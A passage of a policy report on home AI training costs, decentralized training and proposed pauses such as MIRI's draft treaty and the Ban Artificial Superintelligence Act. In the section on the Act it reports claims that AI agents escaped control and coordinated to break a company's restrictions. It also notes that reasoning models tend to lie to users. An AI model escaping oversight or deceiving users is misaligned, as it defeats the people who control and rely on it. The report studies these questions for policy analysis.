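These rates are assumptions, and the formula also assumes that they stay constant for the whole period, which isn't guaranteed. Five or ten years of data on an exponential trend is weak evidence about the next thirty-eight. The calculation also needs a starting price, which we have for existing capabilities because somebody has paid for them, but not for superintelligence.

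### Retraining GPT-2 for $48

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, then its best language model, for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests by training a model for three hours on eight rented H100 chips, for about $73 (note reproduced in Willison, 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

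By March the price had fallen to $48 and the time to two hours, according to the project page of Karpathy's *nanochat*. The job could cost about $15 on spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount. A single H100 would produce nearly the same result in 16 hours. A good gaming card, running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take four to five days, provided the user adjusted the program to fit the card's smaller memory.

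A hobbyist can now afford to train a model with GPT-2-grade ability, but such a model is of little use. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. The training run uses 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the same rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $120 million, and $1,000 would buy less than a hundred-thousandth of it.

The case also shows that the projection is too fast. At a 4.05-fold decline each year, the cost of training GPT-2 should have fallen from $43,000 to about $2.40 in seven years, but Karpathy paid thirty times that. At the 2.5-fold yearly decline his figure implies, the fall from $100 million to $1,000 would take between 12 and 13 years instead of 8.

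### Do small training runs get the same gains?

One explanation for the shortfall is that algorithms have improved less for small training runs than for large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the changes they tried each cut the computing needed by less than half, and the percentage saved by each was about the same at every model size.

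The big exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the larger budgets of 2023 and estimated the advantage at about 350 times. A better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text brought a further 3.7-fold gain, also mostly at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new algorithms may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers expect from chips over ten years.

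Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. But Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a similar answer another way. They trained models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about what a gaming card can do in a day at full speed. Efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, but the two together gave about 15-fold, less than their product. If chips also improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, the fall from $100 million to $1,000 takes 15 years. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains. They also tested simple multiple-choice skills, and the numbers for programming might have been quite different.

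A hobbyist contest provides some evidence on the other side. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a public race to train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The contest involved only one tiny model with one fixed target, and METR warns that what helps at that size may differ greatly from what matters for models a thousand times larger.

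On balance, the usual 3 times a year probably overstates what someone training from scratch on a home budget has been getting.

### The memory shortage

Hardware trends can also make it harder to run AI at home for a while, as they have in 2026. Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* cites an estimate by the market research company IDC that AI data centres will use 70% of this year's high-end memory chips. PC makers have responded by raising prices and putting less memory in each machine, which limits the AI models it can run. Microsoft now sells a Surface Laptop with only 8 GB.

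凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report on IDC's December forecast, reports that the average PC cost about 20% more in the first three quarters of 2026 and that IDC expects a further rise of 15.7% in 2027. In June, IDC (2026) expected no relief before the end of 2027, but it has since moved the date to late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

The two increases total nearly 40%, which cancels about a year of hardware progress at 1.35 times a year. Algorithms improving threefold each year would offset that in under four months. Some of the rise in the average also comes from cheap machines disappearing from shops, so an enthusiast who already planned to buy an expensive one may face a smaller increase. The shortage delays the spread of AI to homes, possibly by several years for people with little money, but it looks like an interruption in the trend.

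### How much home AI owes to the laboratories

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on one gaming graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Yet even at the projection's central rates, a hobbyist would have to wait eight years to train what a company can train today for $100 million. Both can be true because almost everyone with a capable model at home is using weights that a company paid to train and then published.

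Home users' own work also depends on the companies. The largest recent time saving in Karpathy's project, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came when he switched to a dataset from Nvidia. Contributors to the speed contest also rely on published research, which they often cite alongside their records. The lag at home is therefore short mainly because companies publish so freely, and much less because the cost of training is falling.

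### Which causes would survive a pause?

If governments stopped all large training runs and left everything else alone, chips would keep improving as long as customers paid for them, and companies would still need chips to run their existing models. If the pause did reduce data centre construction, chipmakers would have less money for new designs. Memory might become cheaper for home buyers, but Hunt reports that IDC's analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if the AI boom slows.

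Small-scale research would also continue unless the pause banned it. Better data may be the most durable source of gains, because researchers can test a new dataset on small models. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could do this sort of work by trial and error, in which case it might speed up. A fixed cap in FLOP would then allow more capable models over time. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what used to take nine times as much computing. MIRI accepts that nobody can predict what a capped run will produce while algorithms and data are still improving.

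A cap on computing would reduce the gains from methods that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not use these methods fully or discover them easily. A method that matters in a large run may look mediocre in a small test. The size of the loss would depend on how high the cap was set. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and a cap on only the very largest runs would leave many such experiments legal.

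Distillation and new open-weight releases would help home users only until they caught up with the best models from before the pause. Existing models would still get cheaper to run every year, but anyone who wanted more capability at home would have to find a way to train it, and progress would be slower on a small budget.

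## Could private individuals train dangerous models themselves?

An individual can train a downloaded model a little further for a few dollars, but training a competent general model from scratch costs millions. Groups pooling their machines over the internet have trained models from scratch that are about as good as the open-weight models of 2023. These costs apply to today's methods, and nobody knows how little computing a dangerous system might need with a better method.

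### Training from scratch

A simple rule gives the approximate computing needed to train a language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each training token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, these figures apply only to the weights that process that token.

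An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a good gaming card does a tenth of that. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, which is close to the price per operation that Karpathy paid.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | One gaming card | Sixteen H100s | Cost at $1 million per 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | A model as good as GPT-2 | 5 days | 42 minutes | $40 |
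| 10²² | | 3 years | 7 days | $10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | | 3 centuries | 730 days | $1 million |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,300 years | 8 years | $4 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4's generation | 6,300 years | 40 years | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ | The largest runs of 2025 | 32,000 years | 200 years | $100 million |

These times are optimistic, because chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, since the computer has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A card with 32 GB therefore has room for about two billion weights, far too few for the larger models in the table.

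Nobody would start a three-century run, because it would be quicker to wait. If a fixed budget buys about four times as much effective computing each year, a hobbyist could wait a little over four years, buy a new card, and finish the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run within about five years in total. If effective computing per dollar only doubles each year, the total is eight or nine years. Both estimates assume that the memory problem also goes away and that researchers keep publishing better methods.

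Specialised models can be much smaller. Training AlphaFold took 10²⁰ FLOP, which a gaming card could perform in about 12 days. An individual could therefore get enough computing power to train a model of that size, but would still need suitable data and the skill to design the model.

Even well-connected academics depend on outside help to train general models. In August 2026 Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. The run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), and uses eleven Nvidia systems of 72 chips each for about three months. A gaming card would need more than 850 years to do the same computation. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion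 parameter model training run launched* (2026).

### Further training of a downloaded model

Someone who starts from published weights can skip the most expensive part of training, which the developer has already done. If a home user trains a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each, going through the set five times, the same rule gives a total of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a little over a day on a gaming card, or less than $10 of rented time. To save memory, people usually leave the downloaded weights as they are and train a small number of additional ones.

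More thorough fine-tuning costs thousands of dollars. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-weight model that could only continue text to follow instructions, using 14.8 billion tokens. This took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute used in the original training, and would cost about $6,000 at the table's rate. The resulting model scored 26% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 11% for the chat version of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 70B.

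Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines particularly well. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a project by the company Prime Intellect that used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. These machines supplied four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

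Further training on a small budget mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has, or adapts it to a speciality. How dangerous the result can be therefore depends heavily on the published model that the individual starts with. If a downloadable model already has most of a dangerous skill, an individual may be able to afford the training needed for the rest. Training such a model further is the most realistic way for a private person to produce a dangerous model today, and it doesn't require any advance in methods.

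### Training together over the internet

Many home users might try to jointly train a model that none of them could train alone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company linking several of its own data centres. The company owns all its sites and can lay fast cables between them, whereas volunteers have ordinary internet connections and can leave at any time.

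Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, the chips update one another several times a second. A single update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 updates, which Epoch AI calculates would take 5,000 years.

The solution is to communicate rarely and send very little. Covenant-72B, the model that Lidin and colleagues trained from scratch before teaching it to follow instructions, worked in rounds:

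1. Each participant starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for 20 minutes.
2. Its computer works out how much each weight has changed and divides the changes into blocks of 4,096. From each block it sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. A block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold saving. The computer keeps what it left out and adds it to the next round.
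3. A checking program tests whether the updates actually improve the model, which helps to exclude faulty or dishonest participants.
4. Everyone downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the result. Communication takes about 70 seconds per round.

The finished model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 66%, though it did worse on some other tests. But the project was not suited to home users, since Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round.

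Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, came closer to using home computers. In May and June 2026, it spent 40 days training an 8.6-billion-weight model with the help of 330 outside machines, more than half of which used top gaming cards. It cut the model into seven stages, so that a machine needed enough memory for only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Text passes through the stages in order, and each machine sends its intermediate results to the next. Uncompressed, one batch of results would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit connection, so the designers restricted the model to results that fit in a hundredth of the space.

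Pluralis's training run performed 3 × 10²² FLOP, at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. One gaming card would have needed nearly ten years. Yet the same computing would cost only about $30,000 to rent, so anyone with that much money and cloud access could do it without recruiting hundreds of strangers. The swarm also depended on Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, supplied 44 machines in all, and controlled who could join. Contributors held only a piece of the model, so lending a card did not give them a working copy.

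### How far could a swarm grow?

Pluralis, which has an obvious interest in the answer, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that there is no fundamental technical barrier to decentralized training. Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology but doubts that anyone could assemble enough machines. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. Compute for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

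Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis' model exceeded that range, so neither is evidence that the 20-fold growth has continued into 2026. Communicating rarely also makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Results with up to eight groups of machines suggest that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same performance.

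To gauge the upper limit, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin's participants are paid, and most of them are not hobbyists.

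Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet probably won't reach the frontier this decade, though it may not be far behind. At the average speed per machine in Pluralis' run, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need well over 100,000 machines, even before allowing for the efficiency lost at larger scale. An organiser would have to recruit so many people that secrecy would be almost impossible. A lone person defying a pause would gain much less from joining such a project than from downloading an existing model.

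### How little computing might be enough?

All these comparisons assume that methods stay as they are today. MIRI, whose draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, admits that this limit is a gamble because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. Researchers can predict how well a model will guess the next word, but they cannot use that to forecast when a model will be able to do AI research or design a weapon.

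In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks the computing requirement could be tiny, a scenario he calls "brain in a box in a basement". He expects superintelligence to come from a learning method that researchers have yet to find, rather than from language models. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design that evolved on the savannah.

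Byrnes estimates the computing power needed by counting signals in the brain. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats 10¹⁴ operations a second as a cautious upper limit on what a machine would need to match this. That is close to the speed of a gaming graphics card. He also estimates that a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which would fit in the card's memory.

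If such a system needed twenty years of learning at human speed, training it on a gaming card at 10¹⁴ operations a second would take twenty years. But Byrnes expects training to need 1,000 times less computing than the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP used for language models in 2022. That would be about 10²¹ FLOP, or four months on one card. He thinks tens of thousands of people and groups would then be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, and that knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly.

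A commenter on MIRI's proposal thought even 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough. That is about 28 hours on one H100, at a cost of roughly $100. The commenter concluded that no one could realistically enforce a limit that low, so no plan should depend on one. With today's published methods, 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train two or three models at GPT-2's level. Today's frontier models take 10²⁶ FLOP, so methods would have to become a million times more efficient just to match them with 10²⁰. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year, that would take 12 to 13 years. Reaching superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP any sooner would require the kind of break with existing methods that Byrnes describes.

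### Is such a break likely?

Counting the brain's signals may be a poor guide to what a gaming card can do. One reader of Byrnes's earlier post accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ but pointed out that the brain's signals are sparse (few connections are active at any moment) and that a GPU handles neural circuits very differently. A card reaches its rated speed on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, and it could run far more slowly if it had to fetch scattered numbers from memory for each signal.

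Another objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found a much better method already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. Critics in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. A defender replied that all these designs might share the same limitation. Someone else noted that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Experiments of that size are therefore becoming affordable to many more groups.

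Language models have kept improving quickly since Byrnes wrote, which weakens his case that progress must come from something else. Their improvement is little evidence about whether a far more efficient method also exists. The brain is good evidence that learning can be more efficient than it is in today's machines, but it gives little reason to think anyone is about to discover how.

Finding a method may also take far more computing power than using it. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms argues that current open-weight models could not start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In danielms's view, the models are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough, and only the leading laboratories have the vast computing power needed for training and research. The author works for a company that serves open-weight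 models, and so has an interest in keeping them legal, but also wants governments to stop frontier development.

How far AI can speed up its own development depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output is 2CL ÷ (C + L), where C is computing for experiments and L is the labour of researchers, human or artificial. With C and L both at 1, output is 1. If C stays at 1, even unlimited labour can raise output only to 2. If output were instead the average of C and L, more labour could raise it without limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion of self-improvement requires labour to be a good enough substitute for computing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts still disagree widely about whether it is. A home user would have trouble either way, since artificial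 researchers need computing too.

This protection is weaker once someone else has done the experiments. A large laboratory might spend billions discovering an efficient method that a hobbyist could then copy from a published paper. Byrnes thinks the discovery is more likely to come from researchers testing small models and posting their results online, an activity he considers almost impossible to regulate.

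## What would the proposed pauses forbid, and would they reach home users?

Most proposals for a pause restrict very large training runs, or the buildings that house them, and would not affect the models people already run at home. The exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress. As worded, it could criminalize keeping a downloaded model.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

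The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI acknowledges that its 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a gamble. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate, lower limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

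| Size of run | Rule | Time for one gaming card to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 3 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned for post-training | 32 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned for all training | 3 centuries |

The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in Nvidia H100 chips) outside a monitored site. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. The two limits reinforce each other, because 16 hidden H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

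MIRI chose these numbers to exclude most household and personal use. It estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a household would need roughly 50 to 160 PCs to break the hardware rule. The 47 gaming cards that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would count as only 5 to 16 H100-equivalents. Leaving households out also makes the agreement easier to enforce, since a limit low enough to cover gaming PCs would mean inspecting homes. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can check compliance because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

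The agreement would restrict new training but preserve access to current AI that the coalition considers safe. A home user could therefore keep running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, although nobody could legally repeat its training, which used four times the permitted computation. Fine-tuning at home would also remain legal, because a typical run uses about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would need approval.

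Groups that pool their computers would have more trouble. Pluralis' 40-day run over the internet used 3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to have needed approval under the draft. The organisers would have to hand over their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. That seems hard to do with 330 machines belonging to strangers. The Marin project's open model, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception, as it could for some specialised runs, such as medical ones.

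Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. If efficiency triples each year, then in about five years one of today's gaming cards could do in a year of running what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, and in an emergency its director alone could lower them for up to thirty days. But if the limits were lowered as algorithms improved, they would eventually reach home computers, which is Alexander's laptop problem. The draft's main answer is to restrict research into more efficient training as well, so how well it spares households in the long run depends on those restrictions.

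Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. The agreement would also open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the current race does. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which a large minority of respondents at leading AI conferences, 38%, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. The case for accepting decades of lost benefits is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand.

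### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and ban systems with certain dangerous traits.

Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also meets the first definition if someone could easily modify it to perform that well.

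The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

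The part that matters most for home users is the ban on what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason reports that these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
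- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The proposed law would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of the six. People who break it could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a government dissolves the firm.

The sponsors base their case on recent failures to control AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that all three companies had promised to stop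 or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bill, but gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Could someone go to prison for keeping a downloaded model?

Under the wording that Reason reports, the ban on possession would reach home users. It applies to any person, and its prison term is meant for individuals. Someone who has downloaded the weights of GLM-5.3 possesses them in the ordinary sense, even if they have no computer large enough to run the model. GLM-5.3 can build sophisticated cyberattacks, and hacking is one of the traits the ban lists. The pause applies only above 10²⁵ operations, but the ban on possession depends on what a system can do, so it could cover a small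 model too.

It is less clear how far the ban covers models small enough to run on a gaming card, and the trait of deception creates the most doubt. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, observe that current models, especially those that reason at length, tend to lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. If an occasional lie counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the ban covers practically every capable chatbot, including one that a student runs on a laptop. A court could avoid this result by counting only deliberate or sustained deception. Someone who only uses a hosted model such as Claude through a website would probably not violate the ban, because the weights stay with Anthropic.

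Criminal liability also depends on the user's state of mind. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and in American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A person who downloaded a model for homework help and had never heard of its hacking abilities could plausibly deny being reckless, unlike a security researcher who had read about those abilities and kept the file.

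Courts might still read the ban more narrowly, since a lawyer could argue that a file of weights is not an AI "system" until somebody installs software to run it. Lawmakers could also exempt existing copies. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 let people keep and sell large magazines made before it took effect. A similar exemption would protect today's home users but not anyone who downloaded a new model afterwards.

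Home users were probably not the intended target. Sanders speaks of Big Tech oligarchs. Casar, in remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Nothing that runs on a gaming PC today fits that description, because its owner can turn it off. To punish only the builders of such systems, Congress could delete the word "possess" from the bill or set a minimum size. But either change would remove the only rule in the bill that clearly applies to weights private individuals already have.

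The pause could also affect home users, though less severely. Performing 10²⁵ operations on a gaming card would take more than 3,000 years. But a hobbyist might fine-tune a downloaded model whose developer had already passed that figure. If the law counts the developer's computing, fine-tuning the model over a weekend on one graphics card could count as work on an advanced AI system.

### Does the Act ban the AI people already use?

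Reason bases its main objection on the sponsors' own press release, which says today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates the research is covered either way.

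The broad definition of superintelligence has the same problem. Many current models match or exceed most people at programming, translation and exam questions. The text does not specify whether these already count as a broad range of tasks, or whether to compare models with an average person or an expert.

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* answers the objection about vagueness with a point it attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that laws routinely regulate categories that need expert interpretation. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a fair defence of a rule that a specialist agency applies to a few companies, which can ask the agency what it means, but it is a poor defence of prison sentences for individuals, who need to know in advance which files are illegal.

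Covering today's systems may also be deliberate. Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if no existing system had any. Anthropic or OpenAI could retrain a hosted model and replace it for everyone at once, but the owners of copies on private disks would have to delete or retrain those copies themselves.

Some critics share the sponsors' worries but want a different law. Marcus, for example, has supported a federal AI agency since testifying to the Senate in 2023. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar tells critics who say the bill goes too far that it would not pause all AI, and he says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

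In November he also called for a narrower measure, describing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement as an important priority for the next Congress. The current bill uses that term once and never defines it, according to Reason. The narrower law would probably have little effect on home users if danielms is right that only the leading laboratories have enough computing power for such work.

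### The data centre moratorium

In March 2026, six months before the broader bill, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate. It would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its components with liquid.

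A gaming PC under heavy load draws about one kilowatt, so reaching 20 megawatts would take around 20,000 of them. Many gaming PCs have liquid cooling, but that alone would not make them data centres. The bill gives no number for "at scale", but a court would be very unlikely to apply those words to a computer in a bedroom. A home user could go on downloading, running and training models as before.

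Existing data centres could also keep training new models, and companies could still publish the weights. Over time, the ban on upgrades would leave American companies with ageing chips, which would slow frontier training. If the moratorium eased the memory shortage, it could make home AI slightly cheaper.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passes laws that expressly end it, and those laws would have to do a great deal:

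- make the government review AI products before release;
- protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the wealth it creates;
- stop data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- give local communities a veto over construction.

To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries could meet that standard soon, because the comparison also covers the bill's workers' and environmental provisions. The ban would therefore cut most of the world's data centres off from American chips, but it would not stop shops abroad from selling gaming cards to ordinary customers.

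The Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026) dismisses the moratorium as a distraction from Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page draft, which would replace the states' AI laws with a federal framework. Supporters can answer that industry leaders have themselves asked for a slower pace. The moratorium bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. That condition is hard for the bill to meet because it binds only the United States.

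### Higher limits from Aguirre and PauseAI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much looser caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system to 10²⁰ operations a second. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, and it would take a million good gaming cards to reach the cap on running, so neither would affect a household. Society would give up less under a higher cap, since companies could go on improving their products for a while. But a higher cap is also riskier than MIRI's, since a superintelligence might need less computing than it allows.

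PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that stops the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that they are safe. It has defined these as systems with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. No home user could exceed the computing limit by training a model from scratch. The rule on abilities could affect home users, because people already run models at home that are better than GPT-4 was. Read strictly, it would forbid them to train such a model further. A treaty could avoid that by using only the computing limit, but it would then miss small models that acquire their abilities by distillation. The 2023 open letter also used GPT-4 as its threshold, which models run at home have since passed.

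### Countries that do not join

Sanders's bills would bind only the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the frontier as it stood when the pause began, so superintelligence could still be much further off. The six-month figure dates from November 2025, but it fits the lags researchers measured in 2026.

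American home users would hardly notice a pause on American training, because the best open-weight models already come from China and users could keep downloading each new release. If Chinese companies overtook the paused American ones and kept publishing their weights, the best model in the world might be one that anyone could download. Progress in China might slow somewhat without new American models to distil, but there is no reason to expect it to stop. The Act's ban on possession would at least make it illegal to keep such a model, which a limit on training cannot do.

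Casar has responded to the objection that the United States should not stop without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address what happens when a Chinese company carries on. The bill directs the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

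MIRI's draft agreement is meant to solve this problem. The United States and China would run it together, each with a veto, and use their influence to bring in all other countries. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Members would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the coalition could use that time to make sure they did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

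The provision for military force is the most alarming part of the draft. MIRI argues that, even without a treaty, a state might attack a rival it believed was about to build a superintelligence, and that a treaty with inspections and a way to settle disputes gives it better options. This argument is plausible if both governments fear superintelligence. It is less reassuring if only one does, because the other would see an attack on an ordinary data centre.

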